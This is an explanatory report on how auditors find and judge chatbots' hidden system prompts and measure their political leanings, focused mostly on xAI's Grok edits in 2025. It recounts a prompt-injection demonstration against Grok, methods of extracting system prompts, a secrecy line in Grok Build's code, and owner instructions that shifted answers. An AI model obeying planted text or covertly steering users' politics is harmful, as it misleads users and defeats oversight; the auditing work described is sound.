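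The software can fill a blank in a published template with any text. Suppose a template contains a variable called "regional notes", which the software leaves empty for most users. In the month before a referendum, it inserts "stress the cost of leaving" for users in one country. The template on GitHub would not change, so comparing its versions would not reveal the instruction.

In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. Willison describes how an attacker could plant text that made Grok replace one city with another, but only for users in the United States. Rehberger's work shows that Grok could act on such details, so two people with the same published prompt could get different answers. It isn't evidence that xAI targeted anyone, because he was demonstrating an attack by outsiders.

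**Instructions for tools.** A chatbot that can search the web or run programs receives a description of each tool, often with rules for using it. Anthropic leaves these out of its archive. Willison noticed the gap when he compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older prompt explained when Claude could end a conversation with an abusive user, and the newer one didn't mention the subject. But when he asked Fable 5.1, its answer described detailed rules for ending conversations. According to its answer, these rules came from one of several separate blocks of text that the software adds depending on which features are switched on, and other blocks covered memory, web search and citations.

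That is a chatbot's account of its own instructions, which makes it weak evidence, although the rules it described must have had a source. The search instructions matter most for political auditing. The line that kept Grok from citing critics of Musk and Trump in February 2025 was reportedly in the part of the prompt about search results. If Anthropic put a similar line in Claude's search instructions, its public archive would not show it.

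Anthropic also sends Claude reminders during a conversation, for instance when a classifier flags a message. The Opus 5 prompt names six, including an "ethics_reminder" and a "long_conversation_reminder", but doesn't give their text. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic's promise in the prompt that no reminder will loosen Claude's restrictions or ask it to act against its values.

Anthropic's published system prompts apply to its apps, not its API. A researcher who sends Claude 1,000 political questions through the API is therefore testing it without the prompts' paragraphs on candidates and voting, so the results may be accurate for the API but wrong for the apps.

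Even a model reached through the API may be running with instructions from its owner. xAI's repository includes text that the company places in front of API requests, as the index records, and OpenAI appears to have done the same without saying so.

In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, with no system prompt of his own, and it answered correctly. A model can't learn today's date from training data collected months earlier, so hidden text in the prompt must have supplied it. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French and got the right date in French, which showed that his prompt was added to the hidden text rather than replacing it.

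Willison's test proves that OpenAI was supplying information he hadn't provided, but not what else it supplied. Another user, Tommy Hughes, obtained what looked like the full text. It gave the date, stated that GPT-5 was being used through an API, and set the default length of its answers at 3 on a scale of 10. Willison couldn't reproduce the leak, but he thought it was probably accurate because it contained an unusual word, "oververbosity", that had appeared in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting, it answered about 3 out of 10.

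Nothing in that text is political, but hidden text in the API weakens its use as a baseline. Auditors often compare the app with the API and assume that any difference comes from the app's prompt. Hidden text also complicates replays, in which researchers run an old system prompt on a model available through the API to approximate how an earlier version answered. The model then receives the old prompt along with instructions that the researchers can't see.

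### When to believe a leak

Leaks are the main source for the system prompts of ChatGPT and Gemini. *System Prompts Leaks* offers what it calls the complete system message for GPT-5.3 Instant and full instructions for Gemini 3 Pro. But a prompt that the chatbot has invented looks the same as a genuine one.

Confirmation from the company is the best evidence of what a system prompt said. Babuschkin's admission in February 2025 confirmed what screenshots of Grok's reasoning had shown. The May 2025 instruction on "white genocide" is less certain. xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt, but the only wording in circulation comes from Grok.

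Even a confirmed text may not be a system prompt. In 2025 a user extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude Opus 4.5. It described the character Anthropic wanted the model to have, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. But as the index explains, Anthropic had used the document in training, and the model was reproducing it from its weights, not from text placed in front of users' messages. Even when a model reproduces a text accurately, further evidence is needed to show whether it came from training or from a system prompt.

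When a leaked prompt hasn't been confirmed, the next best evidence is that repeated attempts to extract it return the same text. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried to get its instructions in several ways, received the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably the real prompt. Chatbots vary their wording from one answer to the next, so an invented prompt several paragraphs long should come out differently on each attempt. Matching text from people who haven't been in touch with each other is even stronger evidence, because it also guards against a hoax by one of them.

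Matching text from different users is weaker evidence once somebody has posted the prompt online, because a chatbot with a search tool can find the post and a later model may have been trained on it. Ten users could then receive identical text that all comes from one web page. The most valuable matches are those collected in the first hours, before the prompt has been posted.

A leaked prompt is also more credible when the chatbot's behavior fits it, provided that the text predicts something people hadn't already seen. GPT-5's setting of 3 out of 10 is a modest example, though Willison practically asked for a number. Grok's version of its May 2025 instructions fits its behavior that day, but by then its strange replies were all over X, which Grok can search, so it could have inferred an instruction that would explain the complaints.

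#### Grok 4 Heavy

A dispute in July 2025 went through three explanations in quick succession. It concerned Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that spent longer on each answer and required a $300-a-month subscription. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, passed on an anonymous user's report that Heavy had refused to show its system prompt. According to the report, Heavy answered "Yes" when asked whether its instructions forbade it to do so, and sometimes began to print the prompt and then stopped.

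This looked like a reversal of policy, and Willison published the report as evidence of one. In February, Babuschkin had written in a post that has since disappeared that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

He then added two corrections. Another user had got Heavy to display what appeared to be its prompt, which suggested that nobody had ordered secrecy and that the app was failing to show certain formatting marks. That fault would explain the broken-off answers, and the "Yes" would have been the chatbot agreeing with a leading question.

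The second correction undermined the new evidence too. Heavy could search the web while it worked, and the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 was already public, so the text on the other user's screen might have been that prompt. Willison concluded it was impossible to tell, because Heavy showed so little of how it reached its answers.

The case doesn't prove that xAI hid Heavy's prompt or that the displayed text was genuine. An official copy would have settled both questions. I think the display fault is the likelier explanation for the refusal, because it accounts for the partial answers without assuming a secret policy. A year later, though, xAI did write an instruction to keep a prompt secret. Willison found a line in Grok Build's code telling the tool's helper agents not to reveal their system prompt, though the main agent's prompt has no such line.

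#### The exposed personas

A leak in August 2025 was far more reliable because it didn't depend on a chatbot reciting its prompt. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for a range of characters, including a doctor, a therapist and Ani, an anime girlfriend. TechCrunch then confirmed the exposure, according to TipRanks' *Grok's Various Role-Play Personalities Have Been Exposed Publicly*.

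One prompt read in part, "You are a crazy conspiracist." It gave the character wild theories about everything and a habit of watching Infowars, the conspiracy broadcaster. 404 Media described it as an instruction to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. The text was on the company's own site and two newsrooms saw it, so the model almost certainly didn't invent it.

It is less clear what the text shows about steering, because it governed only one character and ordinary Grok did not receive it. A user who picks a ranting conspiracist for fun knows roughly what to expect, but a user who met the character without that label would not. The exposure also revealed another gap in the repository, since the Future of Life Institute's list from that November includes no personas.

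TipRanks also said that earlier leaked prompts showed Grok using Musk's posts as a guide on controversial questions. As far as the record shows, that is wrong. The evidence for this behavior was Grok 4's visible searches, and the prompt that Willison obtained at the time didn't mention Musk. TipRanks presented behavior that Grok may have learned in training as a written instruction from its owner, which is a much more serious charge.

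## How is a chatbot's political leaning measured?

Auditors have to measure a chatbot's answers to find out how far its owner's instructions moved them, because even a complete copy of the instructions doesn't show this. They do so in four main ways. They give the chatbot an opinion questionnaire, send it prompts that differ only in political slant, ask members of the public to rate what it writes, or sort its open-ended answers by hand. In most of these tests, most chatbots lean left, but the results differ on how far they lean and which lean furthest.

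### Opinion questionnaires

The easiest method is to give the chatbot a quiz written for people. Researchers often use the Political Compass, a set of 62 statements that places a respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to authoritarian). In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave the test to 26 models ten times each. Their software entered every answer on the official website and recorded the resulting position. They report that 96.3% of the models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant, which Timoneda gives as 25 of the 26. None landed on the economic right.

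The Swiss questionnaire Smartvote, which matches voters with candidates, shows how the scoring works. One of its 75 questions is "Should Switzerland introduce a national minimum wage of CHF 4,000 per month?" A yes counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and no as 0, with nothing in between. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house, using the squared gap between them:

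agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared gap ÷ 10,000)

Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to a question about the minimum wage. That answer is 25 points from a politician's "yes", which counts as 94% agreement on that question, and 75 points from a "no", which counts as 44%.

The models clustered to the left of the parliament's center. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

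Barmettler then had nine leading models vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referenda from 2021 to 2026, based mainly on the short summary in the official voters' booklet. One, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused nearly every time, which left eight. On the questionnaire, these models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, but in the referenda they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it took in the referenda, although with eight models only a very strong link would have shown up.

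### Paired and slanted prompts

AI companies have built tests that are closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the mildly conservative version is "What are the biggest costs of an open US border with Mexico?" The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". By OpenAI's standard, a chatbot may match the user's tone but should give the same facts and range of views whichever version the user asks.

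Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts raised the score more than charged conservative ones did.

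OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But that total includes responses about nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes and computer code, so the figure doesn't show how often political answers are slanted. OpenAI also wrote the prompts, the standard and the grading instructions. For someone looking for steering, the bigger problem is that the overall score doesn't distinguish left from right, so an owner could move a chatbot from mildly left to mildly right without changing the score.

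Anthropic tests a model with paired prompts that request opposing positions. An auditor might request one essay in favor of rent caps and another against them, then check whether they are equally thorough and well written. Harvey's *Anthropic* (2025), an article for the trade site eWeek, reports that the company ran the test on six models, including competitors', and released the data so that rivals could check it. The choice of grader can affect the result. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which Claude and GPT-5 graded the same pair differently, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation.

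A model can pass this test and still lean politically. It may write an excellent essay for either side on request, but give only one side's arguments when a user asks what should happen.

### Ratings by the public

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth asked ordinary readers to judge slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants compared anonymous answers in pairs. Grimmer told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they judged which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were biased, and then the direction of any bias.

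*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven. Participants saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. They could not reliably tell Google's or DeepSeek's models from neutral, but they rated the models from Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning. The study came out in May 2025, about two months before xAI told Grok to assume that the media are biased.

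The researchers also found that adding an instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted. This shows auditors that public ratings can reflect the effect of a prompt edit. But Harrison notes that surveys of this size cost too much to repeat regularly, and an owner can edit a prompt any day.

### Free answers sorted by hand

In June 2026, the Washington Post ran its own test using the Stanford and Dartmouth questions. A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). One question concerned Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. OpenAI's model answered that the ruling should be overturned, which counted as left only. Google's and Anthropic's models each gave views from both sides,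 which counted as both.

Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (2026) gives the full percentages, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the model versions. Arya is the chatbot of the right-wing social network Gab.

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
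| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

OpenAI's 3% represents a single answer, so the test had about 30 questions. Grok's 40% to 33% lead for left-leaning answers is therefore a difference of two answers, which is weak evidence for the widely repeated finding that even Grok leans left. The Post asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable, but this only shows that Grok answers these questions consistently. Another 30 questions might have reversed the result.

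The Post also told the models to write no more than 30 words. An Anthropic spokesman objected that this isn't how people use Claude, which usually has more room for context. The objection is reasonable, since it's hard to explain both sides of the electoral college debate in 30 words, though Gemini usually came close. Google and OpenAI told the Post they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. The Post used the API with its own system prompt, so its results describe the models more than the apps. An instruction an owner had placed only in an app would not have affected the results.

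The Decoder noticed that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, matching Musk's, and inferred that someone had intervened on that topic. One matching answer is weak evidence of intervention, because Grok 4 was already looking up Musk's opinions in July 2025 and nobody found an instruction telling it to.

### One question in two formats

Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth asked language models whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba responded in favor of abolition, on the grounds that it "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". Its answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters placed it on the left. A Google model instructed to be neutral produced strong arguments for both sides and the conclusion that there was no consensus.

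Suppose a questionnaire presents the same issue as the statement "The death penalty should be abolished", with Smartvote's four options. The Alibaba model would presumably answer yes and score 100. None of the options fits the Google model's answer. If the prompt insists on a choice, it might pick "rather yes" and score 75, one step away from the Alibaba model. The Post's coding would place the two models far apart, with the Alibaba model as "left only" and the Google model as "both sides".

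If the Google model refused to choose, Barmettler's method would record 50, the midpoint, and the refusal would look like a moderate opinion. He excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions and found the same overall lean whatever number he substituted for the remaining refusals. A smaller audit might not take those precautions. Timoneda counts an answer that only lists both sides as a kind of refusal, so Gemini's 93% could reflect balanced answers or a failure to answer at all.

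Forced-choice questions exaggerate some differences and hide others, but they don't create the leftward lean by themselves. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examines open-ended answers from eight models, recording which arguments they include, put first and develop most. All eight leaned libertarian-left on each measure, but to different degrees. On economic questions, GPT-4o opened with a left-wing argument 61% of the time and Grok 4 52% of the time.

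### Why the instruments disagree

Following individual companies from test to test shows the conflicts most clearly. The first row uses scores from *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), on a scale from −2 (furthest left) to +2 (furthest right).

| Test | Google | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | −1.23, tied for furthest left of six models (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Not included | −1.23, tied for furthest left (R1) |
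| Swiss referenda | Refused 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Voted yes on 6% (Grok 4.20) | Voted yes on 54% and sided mostly with the center (V3.2) |
| Public ratings | Close to neutral | Second furthest left of eight companies | Close to neutral |
| Washington Post | 7% left only, 0% right only (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 40% left only, 33% right only (Grok 4.3) | 70% left only, 7% right only (V4 Pro) |

Results for Grok differ partly because the versions tested were different. The public rated xAI's models before the July 2025 changes, and the Post tested Grok a year after them. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found yet another result for Grok using role play. Across 20 scenarios, seven of the eight models leaned left, while Grok averaged slightly right of center, but its scores varied so much that the average could be due to chance.

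Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that rephrasing the prompt can significantly change a model's score, while settings such as the amount of randomness allowed barely affect it. Sakhawat and colleagues report that differences between models accounted for roughly 90% or more of the variation in their scores. The rest was variation between repeat runs of a standard prompt, so the result shows that the models are consistent but doesn't show that wording has no effect.

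The order of the options matters most with weaker models, some of which pick an option by its position regardless of its content. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) shuffles the options so that these position biases cancel out and such a model scores near zero. A truly moderate model would also score near zero, so the paper treats small scores as a sign that the test has picked up little political signal.

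A chatbot's measured leaning can depend on the language of the questions. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the Swiss referenda, but Mistral's model did so on only half. Mistral's model voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though the Romansh figure is based on only about 28 answers because the model refused many of the questions. *Large Means Left* (2025) used a German voting quiz and found that translating the statements into English changed two Llama 2 models' agreement with the parties by about six points on average.

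A chatbot's measured leaning depends partly on which questions the test includes. Ceron and colleagues, cited by Barmettler, found that models leaned left on welfare and the environment but right on law and order, so a quiz with more questions about welfare than about crime will make them look more left-wing. Statements also differ in how easy they are to agree with. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for this with a method from educational testing, where a correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one.

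An axis can also measure something other than its label. Sakhawat and colleagues gave their models a second quiz, SapplyValues, which separates attitudes to authority from attitudes to culture. Scores on the Political Compass's social axis correlated almost not at all with the authority scale (0.05) but fairly strongly with cultural progressivism (−0.64). The "libertarian" in "libertarian-left" may therefore reflect only a model's progressive answers on culture, not distrust of the state.

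Barmettler also attributes the referendum results mainly to the items, since questionnaires cover general principles, while referendums are about specific bills with costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most bills will agree with them less, even if it has no bias against the left. This fits Mistral and Grok well. Grok voted no on 91% of progressive proposals and 94% of conservative ones. The explanation doesn't fit the other six models, which voted yes on between 45% and 65% of the bills, yet their agreement still shifted away from the left.

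Memorization could account for part of the shift. GPT-5.4 voted with the eventual majority in 47 of the 48 referenda, and it may have read the results during training. Barmettler argues that knowing the results wouldn't align a model with any particular party. But it would align a model with parties that are usually on the winning side, as the Swiss center parties tend to be. The best evidence against memorization is that models matched the outcome about as often in votes held after their release, though there were few of those. Tests built from parliamentary votes, such as the one in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026), could show whether the pattern holds outside Switzerland.

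Studies define the political center differently. Barmettler measures distance from the average member of the Swiss parliament, while the Stanford and Dartmouth study uses Americans' perceptions of slant. The same opinion can therefore count as left-wing in one study and moderate in the other. For example, opposition to the death penalty is a partisan position in the United States, but hardly in Switzerland, which abolished it long ago.

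### What would a neutral answer be?

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that political neutrality has no clear definition, so "political bias", meaning a departure from it, can't have one either. People who accuse a chatbot of bias, or defend one against that charge, usually appeal to public opinion, equal treatment or accuracy.

If neutrality means the midpoint of public opinion, a chatbot's views should be close to the average citizen's. Schaul points out that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Pollsters can measure this midpoint, but it changes from year to year and from country to country, and a majority can be wrong about a matter of fact.

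Under the equal-treatment standard, a chatbot only has to give each side a fair hearing, regardless of public opinion. The developers' tests and the Post's coding all rely on this standard, and readers seem to like the results. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. But someone still has to decide which questions have two sides. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favor. Many scholars also object that a middle position is still a position, and that it tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Hall conceded to Harrison that there is "no clean solution to this".

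People who put accuracy first argue that some answers labeled as biased are simply true. Chinasa Okolo of Brookings told The New Republic that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning or "woke", and the magazine adds that auditors may be counting a chatbot's refusal to confirm a conspiracy theory as a left-wing answer. The Decoder similarly objects that, on some topics in the Post's test, a right-leaning answer would contradict the scientific consensus. The objection is right about those topics, but it can't explain most of the lean. OpenAI's model also took the left-wing side on whether to abolish the electoral college and raise taxes on the wealthy, which facts alone can't settle.

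Because there are several standards, an owner can also defend an edit in several ways. In 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, so the company could present the instruction as a matter of accuracy. xAI also told Grok to look for sources representing all parties, which sounds like equal treatment. An auditor who objects to either instruction has to say which standard it fails.

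### Measuring change instead of position

To detect steering, an auditor needs to know whether a chatbot's answers changed, but doesn't have to decide what they should be. Suppose the choice of questions makes every model look 20 points more left-wing than it is, and a chatbot scores 30 points left in June and 10 points left in July. Both scores contain the same error, so the measured shift of 20 points to the right is still correct. An error in where the scale places its center cancels in the same way, as do most effects of wording and language, provided the auditor repeats exactly the same questions in the same form.

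A crude quiz can be good enough to detect a change in a chatbot's political leaning. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. The New York Times used ordinary survey questions from NORC, a polling organization at the University of Chicago, to compare Grok's answers under successive prompts.

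Other faults don't cancel out when an auditor compares a chatbot's results over time. If a chatbot starts refusing questions it used to answer, and the auditor records each refusal as a midpoint, a left-leaning chatbot will seem to have moved right. The choice of questions still matters, because a quiz can only detect movement on the subjects it covers. A quiz without a question about South Africa might have missed the change in Grok in May 2025. A quiz also can't detect a further move left in a chatbot that already gives the most left-wing answer to every question.

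Graders can change as well. The public's idea of the political center may shift between two surveys, and a company may update the model that an auditor uses to score answers. Auditors can correct for this by keeping the old answers and having the same people or the same model grade them alongside the new ones, with no labels to show which are which.

Even a real shift in a chatbot's politics may be unintended. Kamal and colleagues found that further training moved models' Political Compass scores, and that training on political text had no different effect from training on neutral text. A company could therefore change its chatbot's politics by accident while retraining it to write better code. This makes a shift that arrives with a new model weaker evidence of steering than an overnight shift in an unchanged model.

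## Did Grok's answers move when its system prompt changed?

Grok's answers moved when its system prompt changed, but not all in one direction. In September 2025 the New York Times published "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image", which compared Grok's answers to the same political questions under the successive prompts xAI had used since May. By July 11, according to the passage FlowingData quotes, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

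The Times used 41 questions from the polling organization NORC, but it could not put them to Grok as it was the previous May. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) points out that researchers can't find out later how a chatbot would have answered a question that nobody asked it at the time. The Decoder reports that the Times journalists instead took the system prompts xAI had used at various dates, ran Grok through the API with each one, and asked the same questions each time.

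The Times asked Grok its questions repeatedly, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) puts the total at thousands of responses. If the Times tested about six versions, asking each one all 41 questions once would produce 246 answers, so it would take about eight rounds to reach two thousand. None of these reports explains how the Times classified answers as left or right, or how it counted refusals.

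Of the 41 answers, more than half (at least 21) moved right and a third (about 14) moved left, a modest lead of roughly seven or a few more. This count doesn't measure how far the answers moved. The split by subject is more informative. Heise reports that the gap between Grok's economic and social answers widened, which a single left-right score would have hidden because the two movements partly cancel. The Decoder writes only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, but the Times itself reported that those answers had moved left.

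The changes between versions were sharper than the July 11 summary suggests:

| Prompt in 2025 | What xAI changed | What the Times found |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Restored and published the prompt after the "white genocide" replies | Grok declined to say whether left or right had been more violent |
| July 6 | Allowed politically incorrect claims and told Grok to assume media bias | Grok associated the left with more violent incidents |
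| Just after the antisemitic posts | Withdrew the permission | Answers swung sharply left |
| July 11 | Told Grok to be more independent and not "blindly trust" mainstream media | More than half the answers had moved right, about a third left |
| July 15 | Restored a prompt with the permission | No separate figure reported |

In one of The Decoder's examples, Grok moved right on a social question, against the general pattern. On July 8 it said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. The July 8 answer may come from the prompt version without the permission. If so, the change looks larger than it would in a comparison with June.

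xAI also offered businesses a version without the consumer instructions, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". On the same questions it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. "Neutral" here probably means ordinary for a chatbot, since eWeek relays the Times's observation that ChatGPT and Gemini themselves lean left in most studies. PsyPost describes another study in which Grok's views were close to those of other leading models, despite its "anti-woke" branding. Both results suggest that much of what set the public Grok apart in July 2025 came from its instructions.

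### Two answers that Musk complained about

The Times matched some of the changes to Musk's complaints. In one, he objected to Grok's answer in June 2025 that right-wing violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk called the answer a failure, and Xataka On's *'Major Fail'* quotes him in its title. By June 19, Andrei (2025), in *Elon Musk says he wants to "fix" Grok*, had reported his promise of a fix. xAI added its lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims about two weeks later.

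The Times asked Grok which political side had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok replied that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics", but with the July 6 prompt it replied that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

The replay therefore shows Grok moving from a refusal to a right-leaning answer, but the refusal is not the answer that had annoyed Musk. The change counts as a move to the right if the Times coded refusals as centrist, but it doesn't count if the Times left refusals out. The new answer also doesn't contradict the old one about deaths, because one side could commit more acts of violence while the other kills more people. Grok could give the opposite impression by using a different measure.

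The other complaint came on July 10, after a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Latin Times quotes its reasoning that this threat undermines democracy, the rule of law and shared values from within. "Sorry for this idiotic response," Musk wrote. "Will fix in the morning." By the next morning the answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's regular themes, as WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) also recounts.

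The evidence that the prompt changed this answer is weaker than in the violence example, even though Musk appeared to order an answer and get it overnight. The July 11 instructions that The Decoder quotes don't mention birth rates. The Daily Beast found it unclear at the time what answer Musk wanted, since he had previously named declining birth rates, Democratic state judges and empathy as the biggest threats. It also attributed the "idiotic" answer to Grok 4, which xAI had launched the day before, so both the model and the prompt were new that week.

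Grok 4 was also searching for Musk's posts when users asked its opinion. It could have found his views on fertility, or his complaint about the first answer, even if its instructions hadn't changed. To separate these explanations, an auditor would ask the question many times with the July 10 and July 11 prompts, on one model, with search off. If low fertility rates came up only with the newer prompt, the edit would be responsible. If they came up only with search on, Musk's posts would be the better explanation.

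### What a replay holds fixed

In a replay, an auditor downloads a dated prompt, fills in any blanks in the template, and sends it through the API with a survey question. After enough repetitions, the auditor asks the same question with a prompt from another date. The model and settings stay the same, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from the prompt.

This is good evidence about what a prompt does, but it shows what users saw in the past only if the rest of the product, including the model's weights, was the same then. Timoneda ran the same abortion conversations on Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. When simulated users presented themselves as strongly liberal, Grok's average stance score was 9.24 with Grok 3 and 4.41 with Grok 4.3. For moderately liberal users, it was 5.05 with both. Grok took a position in fewer than a third of these replies, so each average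 covers only 22 to 44 answers. Still, someone who replayed a 2025 prompt on Grok 4.3 would learn how that model responds, but could easily be wrong about what Grok 3 had told people.

The Decoder doesn't name the model the Times used. If the reporters ran every prompt on the same model, their comparison of prompts is sound, but the results for after July 9 may not match what Grok 4 users saw.

A replay also needs the complete prompt. The earliest version The Decoder describes dates from May 2025, when, according to Neowin, xAI began publishing its prompts. Kröger and Barkett could not include the "white genocide" prompt in their experiments because xAI never released it. A replay of the published July prompt would lack the retired lines behind the antisemitic posts, so it could produce calm answers for a day when the live account was praising Hitler.

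Search is harder to recreate, because the web and X have changed since then. A study from October 2026 shows how much search can matter. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. Both models had web search. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers that named a major-party candidate (92%), while GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (97%).

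Convovo then switched search off and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the candidate lists might explain some of the refusals. But Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok also refused in 27 of 30 cases without web access.

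Grok's searches brought up nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia, but also a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). A replay without search could have missed nearly all of Grok's Republican recommendations. Convovo also noticed extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some of the Grok requests, so an auditor who supplies an old prompt may be adding it to other hidden instructions.

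Recording answers as they happen avoids these problems. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), an MIT study, questioned a dozen models almost daily before the election, so its team can look up what a model answered on a given day instead of reconstructing it. Metaxa and Engler's own project, AI Watchman, repeats its questions every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion, which returned to normal a week later. OpenAI might have changed an instruction, but the two researchers say such data cannot prove a cause.

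The methods work best together. If a replayed prompt reproduces answers that someone saved at the time, the auditor has reason to trust the reconstruction. Grok's public replies make this check possible for 2025. On July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a reply saying that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Grok's live account posted it after the July edit, so an auditor could check whether the July 6 prompt produces the same answer and the May 16 prompt doesn't.

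### How much of a model's politics comes from its prompt?

The largest figure comes from *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, published July 2026), which covers models from seven companies. It attributes to the system prompt about 88% of the variation in where the models fell on an economic scale, and 93% on a scale from progress to tradition. Differences between the models accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%, respectively.

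The team wrote 12 personas, each a paragraph of 70 to 250 words telling the model what it believed. Each persona pushed the model toward the economic left, the economic right, social liberty or social authority, at one of three strengths from moderate to radical. Each model answered 70 questions ten times with each persona and ten times with none, choosing one of five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The team collected the 63,700 answers over two days in May.

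The percentages depend heavily on how extreme the prompts are. For example, if two models average 48 and 52 on a 100-point scale, each is 2 points from their joint average, so the difference between them contributes a variance of 4 (2 squared). If a left-wing prompt and a right-wing prompt each move both models 40 points, in opposite directions, the prompts contribute 1,600 (40 squared), which is 99.8% of the total. If milder prompts move the same models only 1 point each way, the prompts contribute 1, and their share falls to 20%.

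Bućan and colleagues accept that the high share for prompts is partly a product of their design. They argue that the low share for models is not, because a model that resisted the personas would have stood out. Their result does show that none of the seven models resisted, but the low share also depends on the design. In the example, the models' share drops from 80% to 0.2% just because the prompts became more extreme.

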